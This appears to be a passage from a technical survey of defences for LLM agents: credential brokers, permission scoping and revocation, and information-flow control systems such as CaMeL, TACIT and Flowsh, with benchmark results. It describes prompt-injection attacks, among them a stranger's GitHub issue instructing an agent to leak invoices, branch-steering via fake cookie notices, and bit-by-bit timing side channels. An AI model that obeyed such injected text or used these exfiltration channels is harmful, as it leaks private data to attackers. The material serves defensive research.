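CapScope controls what an agent does on its own machine. Jin and colleagues designed CapSeal, a broker that applies similarly narrow permissions to calls that need a credential.

The agent asks the broker for permission to make a particular kind of call. The broker grants the request, refuses it or requires further approval, depending on its policy. If the request is granted, the agent receives a handle that expires and can be used only a limited number of times. The broker gets the identity of the calling process from the operating system, so the handle is useless to a stranger who reads it in a public comment. Each use must also include a new sequence number, a one-time value and a recent timestamp, which prevents anyone from replaying an old message.

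For web requests, a permission specifies the method, the host, the path and the format of the body. The paper's example allows only POST requests to one path of an AI service, with a body in the format of a chat request. The broker limits the body's size, rejects any authorization header the agent supplies, and adds the real key only if the request meets the conditions.

Acme could use this to allow a single POST request to the comments of issue 412, whose body contains one piece of text. Like any filter that refuses by default, CapSeal would still have to interpret a request that the agent wrote.

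A format check can't catch a comment that falsely denies a security bug, because an honest comment has the same format. For some services, a permission could also specify the exact values in a request. *PAuth*, by Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, points out that OAuth typically grants an app the right to make transfers, even when the user's task calls only for sending $100 to Bob. Acme can't specify the text of a comment in advance, because the agent's job is to write it.

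CapSeal is stricter than Docker with SSH, the protocol for logging in to other machines. Docker lets sandboxed programs use the user's SSH agent, whereas CapSeal runs the command itself and returns the output. The permission specifies the server, the user and how the command must begin, and limits the number of arguments and the length of the output. The broker also compares the server's identity key with a stored copy, in case someone has redirected the connection.

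Most of the paper's measurements concern speed. In 500 trials of each kind, CapSeal added 0.15 milliseconds to a typical web request and 0.21 milliseconds to a typical SSH command. The servers were local and the SSH connection was already open, so these figures measure little besides the broker's own checks. These delays are negligible next to the time a model takes to write a response. CapSeal was also faster than simplified versions of two other systems, which Jin and colleagues reconstructed from public descriptions.

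The evidence on security is more limited. A small set of scripted runs prompted the agent to reveal its API key. The two comparison systems, which gave the agent the key, leaked it every time, while CapSeal never did. Any broker that keeps the key from the agent should also prevent these leaks.

The scripts also tried to use the credentials on the wrong host or path, or with a forbidden SSH command. These attempts failed in all three systems, including the two without CapSeal's limits. The test therefore can't show whether narrow permissions, CapSeal's main addition to an ordinary broker, prevented any misuse.

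The prototype doesn't yet include the broker inside a hardware enclave that the paper describes. Tests with misleading MCP tool descriptions and with SSH servers on a real network are also planned but not yet done.

### Withdrawing a permission during a task

An agent may need a file for only ten minutes of a two-hour task. If it keeps the permission for the whole task, a prompt injection that arrives later can exploit that permission. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes withdrawing each temporary permission when the step that needed it ends, and presents PORTICO, a system that does this.

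In the paper's main example, an agent has to pass a timeout setting from one source file, src/api.py, to another, src/serialization.py:

1. The agent starts with access to src/api.py, its test file and the command that runs the test.
2. It asks for access to src/serialization.py. A contract written before the task allows this, so PORTICO gives it temporary handles for reading and editing the file.
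3. The agent makes the change, and PORTICO runs the tests.
4. The tests pass, which ends the step. PORTICO cancels the handles.
5. If the agent tries to use an old handle, PORTICO refuses.

PORTICO acts only on events from trusted sources, such as a test run that it started or a decision by an authenticated person. A model can't extend its access to a file by claiming to still need it, or end a step by claiming to be finished. The agent may still have the file's name after losing access, but it can't open the file with the name alone.

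Switching acme's proxy to a weaker token after set-up would follow the same principle.

To isolate the effect of withdrawing permissions, Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never cancelled them. Both completed all ten runs of one test. When the agent later tried to reread a file it no longer needed, PORTICO refused in all ten runs, while the other version always allowed it. In six scripted attempts to write with an expired handle, PORTICO blocked all six and the other version blocked none. Six further cases with a live model, covering file edits, changes to git and network requests, gave the same result.

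These results follow almost directly from the design, since a system that never cancels a handle will always accept it. They confirm that PORTICO successfully withdraws permissions, but they don't show how often an attacker would benefit from an old one.

A broader test had the same limitation, because the contract that defined what PORTICO should block also defined what the scoring program counted as a violation. In 17 scenarios with forbidden resources within reach, agents with full access broke the rules in every run, agents with a fixed allowlist did so in 82 per cent, and agents under PORTICO never did. On 14 tasks in real Python projects such as Flask and Requests, agents finished every task without a violation under all the arrangements tested, even full access. Those runs show that PORTICO can work on real code, but they don't show a security benefit.

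The drop in task completion was clearer. On a set of coding tasks, PORTICO completed 161 of 185 runs, compared with 180 for the fixed allowlist. In additional tests on real projects, it succeeded in 31 of 42 combinations of task and model set-up, while a version that kept its permissions succeeded in all 42. Some contracts withdrew access too early or provided no way to restore it, and some models didn't request it again.

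### Requests already sent and approvals out of date

Withdrawing an agent's permissions stops only actions that haven't started. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that revoking an agent's credential doesn't cancel a request the agent has already submitted, because only the service can do that. *Ring-0 by Default* found a similar problem on the agent's own machine, where a coding agent can report that a task has stopped while the process keeps running.

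A sub-agent may begin a queued job after someone cancels the main agent's task. *DelegateGuard* (2026) deals with this by linking each permission to the one it came from, so that when someone revokes the original, every permission derived from it also stops working.

Approvals can also go out of date. In a later paper, Santos-Grueiro (2026) collected 17 security advisories for vulnerabilities, all since fixed, in three agent products. In 12 of them, the approval did not cover what the agent actually did. In the other 5, the facts behind the approval had changed before the agent acted. Santos-Grueiro proposes checking the approval again when the action takes effect.

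Separate permissions also don't enforce a shared limit. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes a task that allows buying one item. If two agents each have permission to buy one, they can together buy two without either exceeding its limit. Acme's triage object avoids this problem because it records the single comment permitted for the whole job.

### Predicting what a task will need

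An agent often finds out which files matter only while it is working, but someone has to set its permissions before then. In PORTICO, agents completed 21 per cent of the runs on the coding tasks when they had only their starting permissions, and 87 per cent when they could request the extra permissions in the contract.

Somebody also has to write the contract, and if it allows access to the wrong file, PORTICO will too. Santos-Grueiro did not measure how long writing a contract takes or whether two people would write the same one.

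CapScope uses a model to predict which permissions a task needs. In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) tested how accurate such predictions are, using 600 office requests for a fictional company, each labeled with which of 15 permissions it required. Noyan trained a small model on 500 of the requests, then tested it and Claude Haiku 4.5 on the other 100.

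| | Left out a needed permission | Added an unneeded one |
|---|---|---|
| Small trained model | 21% of tasks | 23% of tasks |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11% of tasks | 42% of tasks |

Claude Haiku blocked less legitimate work, but it gave a hijacked agent more permissions to misuse. Developers can adjust this trade-off by changing the confidence threshold for granting a permission. Before the tests, Noyan decided that a practical system must leave fewer than 10 per cent of tasks missing a permission and have a precision (the share of granted permissions that were needed) of at least 90 per cent. None of the settings met both requirements.

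Even so, an imperfect prediction can remove a lot of unnecessary access. Limiting each agent to its department's permissions removed 28 per cent of all permissions, weighted by risk. Adding the small model's predictions for each task raised this to 84 per cent, though that includes permissions it should have left in place. The test used invented office tasks, so the error rates for coding could be quite different.

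Agents are also poor at choosing permissions for their sub-agents. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) tested Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as a main agent that had to decide which files each sub-agent could use. Its precision was 35 per cent. In one case, it gave a sub-agent a whole folder of documents when the job required a single legal definition.

The researchers then trained the model on worked examples that specified which files and tools each step needed. Precision rose to 60 per cent, and the share of tasks completed rose from 45 to 57 per cent. Tighter permissions therefore don't have to reduce the number of tasks completed, if the agent learns to choose them well. But at 60 per cent precision, the model still has much access it doesn't need. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) describes a test of ten leading models, which often chose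 more powerful skills than they needed, especially when the request was incomplete or loosely defined.

### The cost of being too strict

Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, measured the effect of limits that are not tailored to the task. They gave 12 coding agents 89 tasks, first with full access and then under restrictions typical of a large company. Under the restrictions, the agents had no administrator rights, couldn't change system files and could contact only approved hosts.

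The restrictions lowered every agent's success rate, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and raised the average cost per task by 16 to 167 per cent. Grok 4.5 had the smallest loss in success but the largest rise in cost. Seven of the tasks were impossible under the restrictions, but the average success rate also fell on the other 82, from 72.5 to 65.1 per cent.

The agents rarely gave up when something was blocked. On two tasks the researchers studied closely, nearly all the extra cost came from workarounds, such as building a tool from its source code because the agent couldn't download it. Across all the tasks, most of the additional failures were runs that timed out or produced a wrong solution.

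Companies could predict some of the additional failures by running known solutions under a proposed policy before giving the work to an agent. For 32 of the 82 tasks, the benchmark's own solution no longer worked under the restrictions, and these tasks accounted for 83.5 per cent of the additional failures.

Davidovich and colleagues didn't test any attacks, so their results show only the drawbacks of restriction. Most of the other studies use their own measures of attacks and completed tasks. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) says researchers have no agreed criteria for comparing authorization systems, and recommends measuring wrongly refused actions, delay and the burden on users as well as attacks prevented.

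### Asking for more permission

If the predicted permissions are too narrow, the agent can ask the user for the missing ones. CapScope supports this, although Bouras and colleagues turned it off for their experiment. When the agent does ask, the possible damage depends largely on how much access the user grants.

*Options, Not Clicks* (2026) replayed 50 real sessions containing 291 moments when an agent went beyond what the user had originally agreed to, for example by writing to a different project's folder. If the user had chosen "always allow" for the tool, none of these would have triggered another prompt. ConLeash, a system that ties consent to details such as the folder, detected 278 of them. An approval limited to one folder therefore keeps most of the benefit of narrow permissions, which a general approval for the tool loses.

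A model can also adjust the permissions as the task proceeds. *Progent* (2025) describes a system in which a model writes the initial policy from the user's request and updates it at each step. An agent might start with permission for one particular email search and get others as it needs them. Bouras and colleagues report that Progent applies narrower policies automatically but requires approval for wider ones.

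The model that writes the updates bases them partly on what has happened during the task, which can include an attacker's text. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent for relying on prompts to constrain this model, and suggests having a separate, isolated model review the updates. CapScope avoids the problem by fixing its ceiling before the project's files are read, but an agent with no user to ask can't recover from a bad prediction.

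Acme's triage job is easier to plan for than most coding work, because the agent does much the same thing for every issue. Acme can write the permissions by hand from the maintainers' instructions, not the issue's text, and test them on old issues. It could also start from logs of earlier runs, but *From Procedures to Permissions* points out that a record of what an agent accessed doesn't show what it needed. If the logs included the stranger's attack, a policy copied from them would allow access to acme/billing.

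## Can permitted calls be stopped from carrying private data out?

Acme's tests need one file from another private repository. Suppose the file contains real customers' invoices, and acme gives its triage agent two objects. One lets the agent run tests and read the invoice file so it can explain test failures. The other lets it post a single comment on the issue it is triaging. A stranger opens an issue that includes instructions to read the invoices and quote them in the comment. If the agent complies, it publishes the invoices using only calls that acme has allowed.

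The agent needs both permissions for its job, so acme can't fix this by removing one. CapScope and similar systems check whether an agent may make a call, not where the data in the call came from. The GitHub MCP leak, in which the owner was entitled to make every call, had the same cause. Acme's rule has to cover how data moves between calls, so that nothing from the invoice file ends up in a public comment. Enforcing such rules is called information-flow control.

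### Labelling data

Information-flow control dates to Dorothy Denning's 1976 work, which *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) cites as a basis for recent agent defences. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes a system that labels each piece of data when it arrives, gives anything derived from that data a label at least as strict, and checks the labels before each tool call.

Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026), in *Flowsh*, use labels with two parts. The integrity part is either trusted or untrusted, and one untrusted input makes the result untrusted. The confidentiality part is the set of people who may read the data. For a result based on two sources x and y,

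readers(result) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

If Ana, Ben and Chi may read one file, and Ben, Chi and Dev may read another, only Ben and Chi may read a summary of both.

An integrity rule permits an action only if no untrusted data influenced it. A confidentiality rule permits sending data only to people who may read it. A developer can require both rules or accept either one. If either is enough, an employee can have the agent email an invoice to someone outside the company, as long as the agent has read no untrusted data. But then the rules won't block the email if the model picks the wrong recipient by mistake.

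At acme, the issue is untrusted and public, while the invoice file is trusted and restricted to staff. Once the agent has read both, its output is untrusted and restricted to staff, so posting a public comment breaks both rules.

Microsoft and GitHub have added labels like these to GitHub's MCP server, and Copilot's command-line agent has experimental support for enforcing them, though only for some tools. GitHub's Agentic Workflows already had safe outputs, which limit the type and number of writes. But according to GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, the product tracked data from private repositories without yet stopping it from leaking.

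Labels are harder to carry through a language model than through an ordinary program, because nobody can tell which parts of the input affected a given sentence of the output. Cai and Wen (2026) point out in *Ghost in the Agent* that data can survive rewording, influence a decision without appearing in it, or return in a later session through the agent's memory. Searching acme's comment for lines from the invoice file would miss a paraphrase. The safe assumption is that everything the model writes depends on everything it has read, but then reading a single issue makes the rest of the run untrusted.

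### CaMeL

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way around this with CaMeL, a system that builds on Willison's 2023 suggestion of dividing an agent between two models. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A planner model sees only the user's request and writes the whole plan as a short program before the agent reads anything. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and answers questions about it, but has no tools. An interpreter, which is an ordinary program, runs the plan, tracks where each value came from and checks the calls against a policy.

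At acme, the request is the maintainers' standing instruction to run the test that covers a new issue and comment on the result. The plan might look like this:

```python
issue   = read_issue(412)
test    = ask_quarantined("Which existing test covers this bug?", issue)
output  = run_test(test)
summary = ask_quarantined("Summarise this result in two sentences.", output)
post_comment(412, summary)
```

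With the stranger's issue, the plan runs as follows:

1. The interpreter fetches the issue and labels it untrusted and public.
2. The quarantined model names a test. The injected text may mislead it, but it can only return more text, which the interpreter stores in `test` with the label untrusted.
3. `run_test` accepts only the names of existing tests. The test reads the invoice file, so the interpreter labels the output untrusted and for staff only.
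4. The quarantined model summarises the output. The summary gets the same label, whether or not it quotes an invoice.
5. The policy doesn't let staff-only data into a public comment, so the interpreter stops the call.

The stranger couldn't add a step to the plan, because the planner never saw the issue. But the interpreter would stop an honest bug report at the same point, since it also depends on the invoice file. Acme has to decide what it is willing to release. It could have `run_test` report separately whether the test passed, declare that one value public, and post one of two fixed replies. These would be less helpful than a written summary, but they couldn't contain an invoice. Deliberately relaxing a label in this way is called declassification.

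Foerster and colleagues stress that isolating the planner fixes which calls run and in what order, but doesn't ensure that the values in them are correct. The stranger could still get the quarantined model to name an irrelevant test that passes, and acme would then tell the public that it couldn't reproduce a real bug.

### Programs that the compiler rejects

CaMeL checks data while the plan runs. Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, do much of the checking beforehand. In their system, TACIT, the agent writes its actions as short programs in Scala 3, whose compiler can record in a function's type which object capabilities the function uses. TACIT wraps private data in a container called `Classified`. The agent's code can process the contents only through this method:

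```scala
def map[U](op: T -> U): Classified[U]
```

The arrow `->` stands for a function that uses no capabilities. Such a function can calculate, but it can't write a file, contact a server or post a comment. Applied to acme's invoices, the rule works like this:

```scala
val invoices = readClassified("invoices.csv")

val count = invoices.map(text => text.length)           // compiles
val leak  = invoices.map(text => comments.post(text))   // does not compile
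```

The first function only counts characters. The second uses `comments`, the object that posts on the issue, so its type includes that capability, and the compiler rejects the program before any of it runs. The count is also in a container, so the agent can't post it either. If the agent prints a container, the model receives only asterisks, while the user sees the contents on a separate channel. A program can also pass a container to a second, trusted model, which returns a summary in another container.

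CaMeL's planner must never read untrusted text. TACIT lets the agent read an issue and then decide what to do next. It assumes that an attacker may completely control the agent's model, so every program the agent writes must pass the same compiler.

Odersky and colleagues tested this on a project with a folder of API keys and other secrets. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax M2.5 each through 120 trials with injected text and 11 in which the user asked for secrets, sometimes under a false identity. With the secrets in containers, neither model leaked any. Without containers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked secrets in 2 trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 11.

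TACIT's guarantee doesn't cover other programs that the agent starts. A test runner doesn't follow Scala's rules, so if acme's test prints the invoices, they won't be in a TACIT container unless acme's own code puts them in one. The researchers recommend allowing only specific safe commands and adding a sandbox.

*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which shares several researchers with TACIT, goes further by letting the model write parts of the program that runs the agent. A developer leaves a gap, written `agent[T](task)`, where T is the type of result the program needs. When the program reaches the gap, the model writes code to fill it, and the compiler checks that code as if a programmer had typed it there. The code can use only the objects available at that point.

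The compiler accepts or rejects each piece of code as a whole. In one example, the model's code subtracts 50 from a balance of 100 and then returns text where the program needs a number. The compiler rejects the code, so the balance stays at 100. An unchecked Python program would have changed the balance before reaching the error.

The effect on ordinary work varied. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, MiniMax M2.5 fixed 41.7 per cent with TACIT and 43.3 per cent with normal tool calls. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service, three models did 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points better with TACIT. On the same benchmark, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 76.0 per cent of 392 tasks with LACUNA and 90.0 per cent with normal tool calls. The LACUNA paper's abstract calls this "on par", which is hard to reconcile with a gap of 14 points. In the retail tasks, the compiler rejected 22.4 per cent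 of DeepSeek's programs. These benchmarks mainly measure how having to write typed code affects a model's success rate, and don't test whether data stays private.

### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo, a benchmark from 2024, does test attacks. It simulates a bank, an office workspace, Slack and a travel service, gives the agent ordinary tasks, and plants instructions in the data the agent's tools return. The table shows how often agents finished the user's task, including 2025 results for CaMeL and results for the two later systems on the same models.

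| Model | System | Banking | Workspace | Slack | Travel | Successful attacks (of about 950) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | CaMeL | 52.8% | 53.8% | 48.6% | 1.4% | 0 |
| | TACIT | 56.9% | 50.5% | 40.0% | 64.3% | 0 |
| | LACUNA | 63.2% | 56.3% | 42.9% | 63.6% | 7 |
| o4-mini-high | CaMeL | 62.5% | 81.4% | 68.6% | 74.3% | 1 |
| | TACIT | 59.0% | 52.9% | 47.6% | 68.6% | 1 |
| | LACUNA | 66.0% | 55.5% | 49.5% | 71.4% | 1 |

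All three stopped nearly every attack. TACIT's one failure was due to the scoring, which counted the attack as successful because the agent quoted a review that mentioned the attacker's hotel, even though it booked the right one. LACUNA's few failures are consistent with Zhao and colleagues' warning that it doesn't stop an attacker from misusing a capability the task needs.

These results don't include an undefended agent for comparison. In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) give a better idea of how much the defense reduces task completion. They ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks with Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, GPT 5.4 and Sonnet 5. The models completed 13 to 17 tasks when CaMeL kept its two-model design but enforced no policies, and only 4 to 6 when it enforced them. The scores with policies are well below the 2025 Slack results, even though the models are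 newer, so the policies were probably stricter.

All four models also resisted all 105 of the benchmark's Slack attacks without any policies. The standard attacks are now too weak to show whether a policy is worth having, so Zhou and colleagues tested a worst case on their own system, ELBA. Agents in ELBA write typed programs in Haskell, and labels restrict what the agents can do after reading untrusted data. Whenever a sub-agent received injected text, the researchers made that text its only instruction.

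Up to 42 per cent of these attacks succeeded without policies, depending on the model, and none succeeded with them in 735 trials per model. But the policies also cut the share of user tasks completed from 67–76 per cent to 40–48 per cent. Better models have made the policies less necessary against ordinary attacks, but the policies still block a lot of legitimate work.

### Plans that depend on what the agent reads

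Acme's plan fits in five lines because triage is much the same for every issue. But to fix a bug, the agent has to read the error message to find out which file to open, then read the file to work out what to change. A planner that can't see the error message can't write those steps in advance.

Foerster and colleagues ran into this problem with agents that operate a computer through its screen. Their planner writes branches for many possible situations, and the quarantined model identifies which one applies. The average plan had 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 tool calls and 4 branches for CaMeL on AgentDojo. On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, leading models kept at most 57 per cent of their normal performance with this design.

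The branches also gave attackers a new way to exploit the agent, by choosing which branch it took. Most of the plans included a step for closing cookie notices, so an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice could get the agent to click through to the attacker's site while still following its plan.

Fides, a similar system from Microsoft, has the planner write one step at a time. By default, Microsoft's version for developers replaces untrusted text with a reference and lets the planner query a quarantined model about it. The planner can also read the text itself, but then everything it does for the rest of the run counts as untrusted. The actions of a coding agent that needs to see error messages will soon count as untrusted.

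### Labels in the shell

Coding agents do most of their work in a shell, where a command's text is a poor guide to its effects. Flowsh, which Kim and colleagues presented in November 2026, watches what each command does instead:

- It records every file the command opens and every server it contacts, and combines their labels into one label for the command.
- Before forwarding a network request, it checks whether the destination may receive data with that label.
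- It holds the command's file changes in a temporary layer until they pass a similar check.
- It stores the labels with the files, so a later session can't lose them.

Flowsh treats every request as a way of sending data, even one that only reads a page, because the server can record the address. This would have stopped the attack on Claude Code that leaked a key through Hugging Face's download counters, if the command's label showed that the agent had read both private and untrusted data.

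The researchers tested Flowsh with GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 office and software tasks, three times each. For the attacks, they assumed that anyone whose text reached the model controlled its output completely. With nobody available to approve exceptions, Flowsh blocked all 40 attacks, while an agent without restrictions fell for all 51. The effect on harmless tasks depended on the data they involved:

| Data the task needs | Runs finished without approvals | Runs finished with approvals |
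|---|---|---|
| Trusted and public | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Trusted and private | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Untrusted and public | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Untrusted and private | 6 of 27 | 21 of 27 |

Flowsh therefore reduced task completion only when a task mixed untrusted and private data, and then it stopped most of the work. Acme's triage job is in the last row because it combines strangers' issues with real invoices and runs when nobody is there to approve anything. Acme could move it to the third row by replacing the real invoices with invented ones. The agent would then have nothing private to leak, and acme would need fewer exceptions.

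Where someone can approve exceptions, Flowsh requests approval much less often than a system that checks every uncertain call. On the same tasks, it made 1.2 requests per completed run, compared with 6.7 for the unrestricted agent when every call that couldn't be proved safe needed approval. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the figures were 0.4 and 9.7, though the agent finished fewer runs with Flowsh (67.8 per cent, down from 77.5). In 39 of 45 attack runs, the first request a reviewer saw was the attack itself.

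That reviewer was simulated and always decided correctly. Real users approve about 93 per cent of Claude Code's requests, according to Anthropic figures that Kim and colleagues cite. Nobody has yet tested whether users would judge Flowsh's rarer and more detailed requests more accurately.

Some of the lost work comes from cautious labelling. Flowsh counts a file as read if a command merely opens it, and gives everything the command produces the same label. All of GitHub gets one label too, since Flowsh doesn't distinguish between pages on the same server. Finer tracking would need separate analysis for each programming language.

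### Writing the policies

Somebody has to decide which data is private and where it may go. To connect another MCP server to Microsoft's labelling software, a developer has to describe each tool's output, write a function that labels it, and write or choose a policy. TACIT needs about 1,000 lines of shared code, plus a few hundred for each customer service domain in its tests.

It's easy to make a mistake in the labels. Microsoft's version of Fides treats the output of an unlabelled tool as untrusted and public. This default protects against injected instructions but not against leaks, though the documentation describes it as the secure choice. If acme forgot to label the tool that reads the invoice file, the system would treat the invoices as public and let the agent post them. Acme could set the default to private, but more calls would be blocked while it labels the remaining tools.

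Exceptions to labels, such as Acme's decision to declare a test's result public, need as much care as the labels themselves. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) calls for principled rules on when a system can safely relax a label. Until such rules exist, developers have to judge each case themselves.

### Choices and timing

Acme's two fixed replies can still reveal something about the invoices. A stranger learns little from the result as long as the agent runs only existing tests. But if acme also lets the agent write new tests based on the issue, the stranger could suggest a test that passes only if the first invoice is for more than $500,000, and learn from acme's reply whether it is.

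Each issue reveals one bit. As with the download counters, that is too slow for copying whole files but fast enough for something short. The stranger could find a whole-dollar amount of up to a million in 20 issues by halving the range each time, since 2^20 is slightly more than a million.

Using the same reply for both results wouldn't stop the leak. The stranger's test could wait ten minutes when the answer is yes, and the time of acme's comment would reveal the answer. Odersky and colleagues explicitly leave timing out of TACIT's guarantees, because code that can't send anything can still take longer for some private values than for others. Acme could post its replies at fixed times and limit how many runs each account can start, but a patient stranger can open more accounts.
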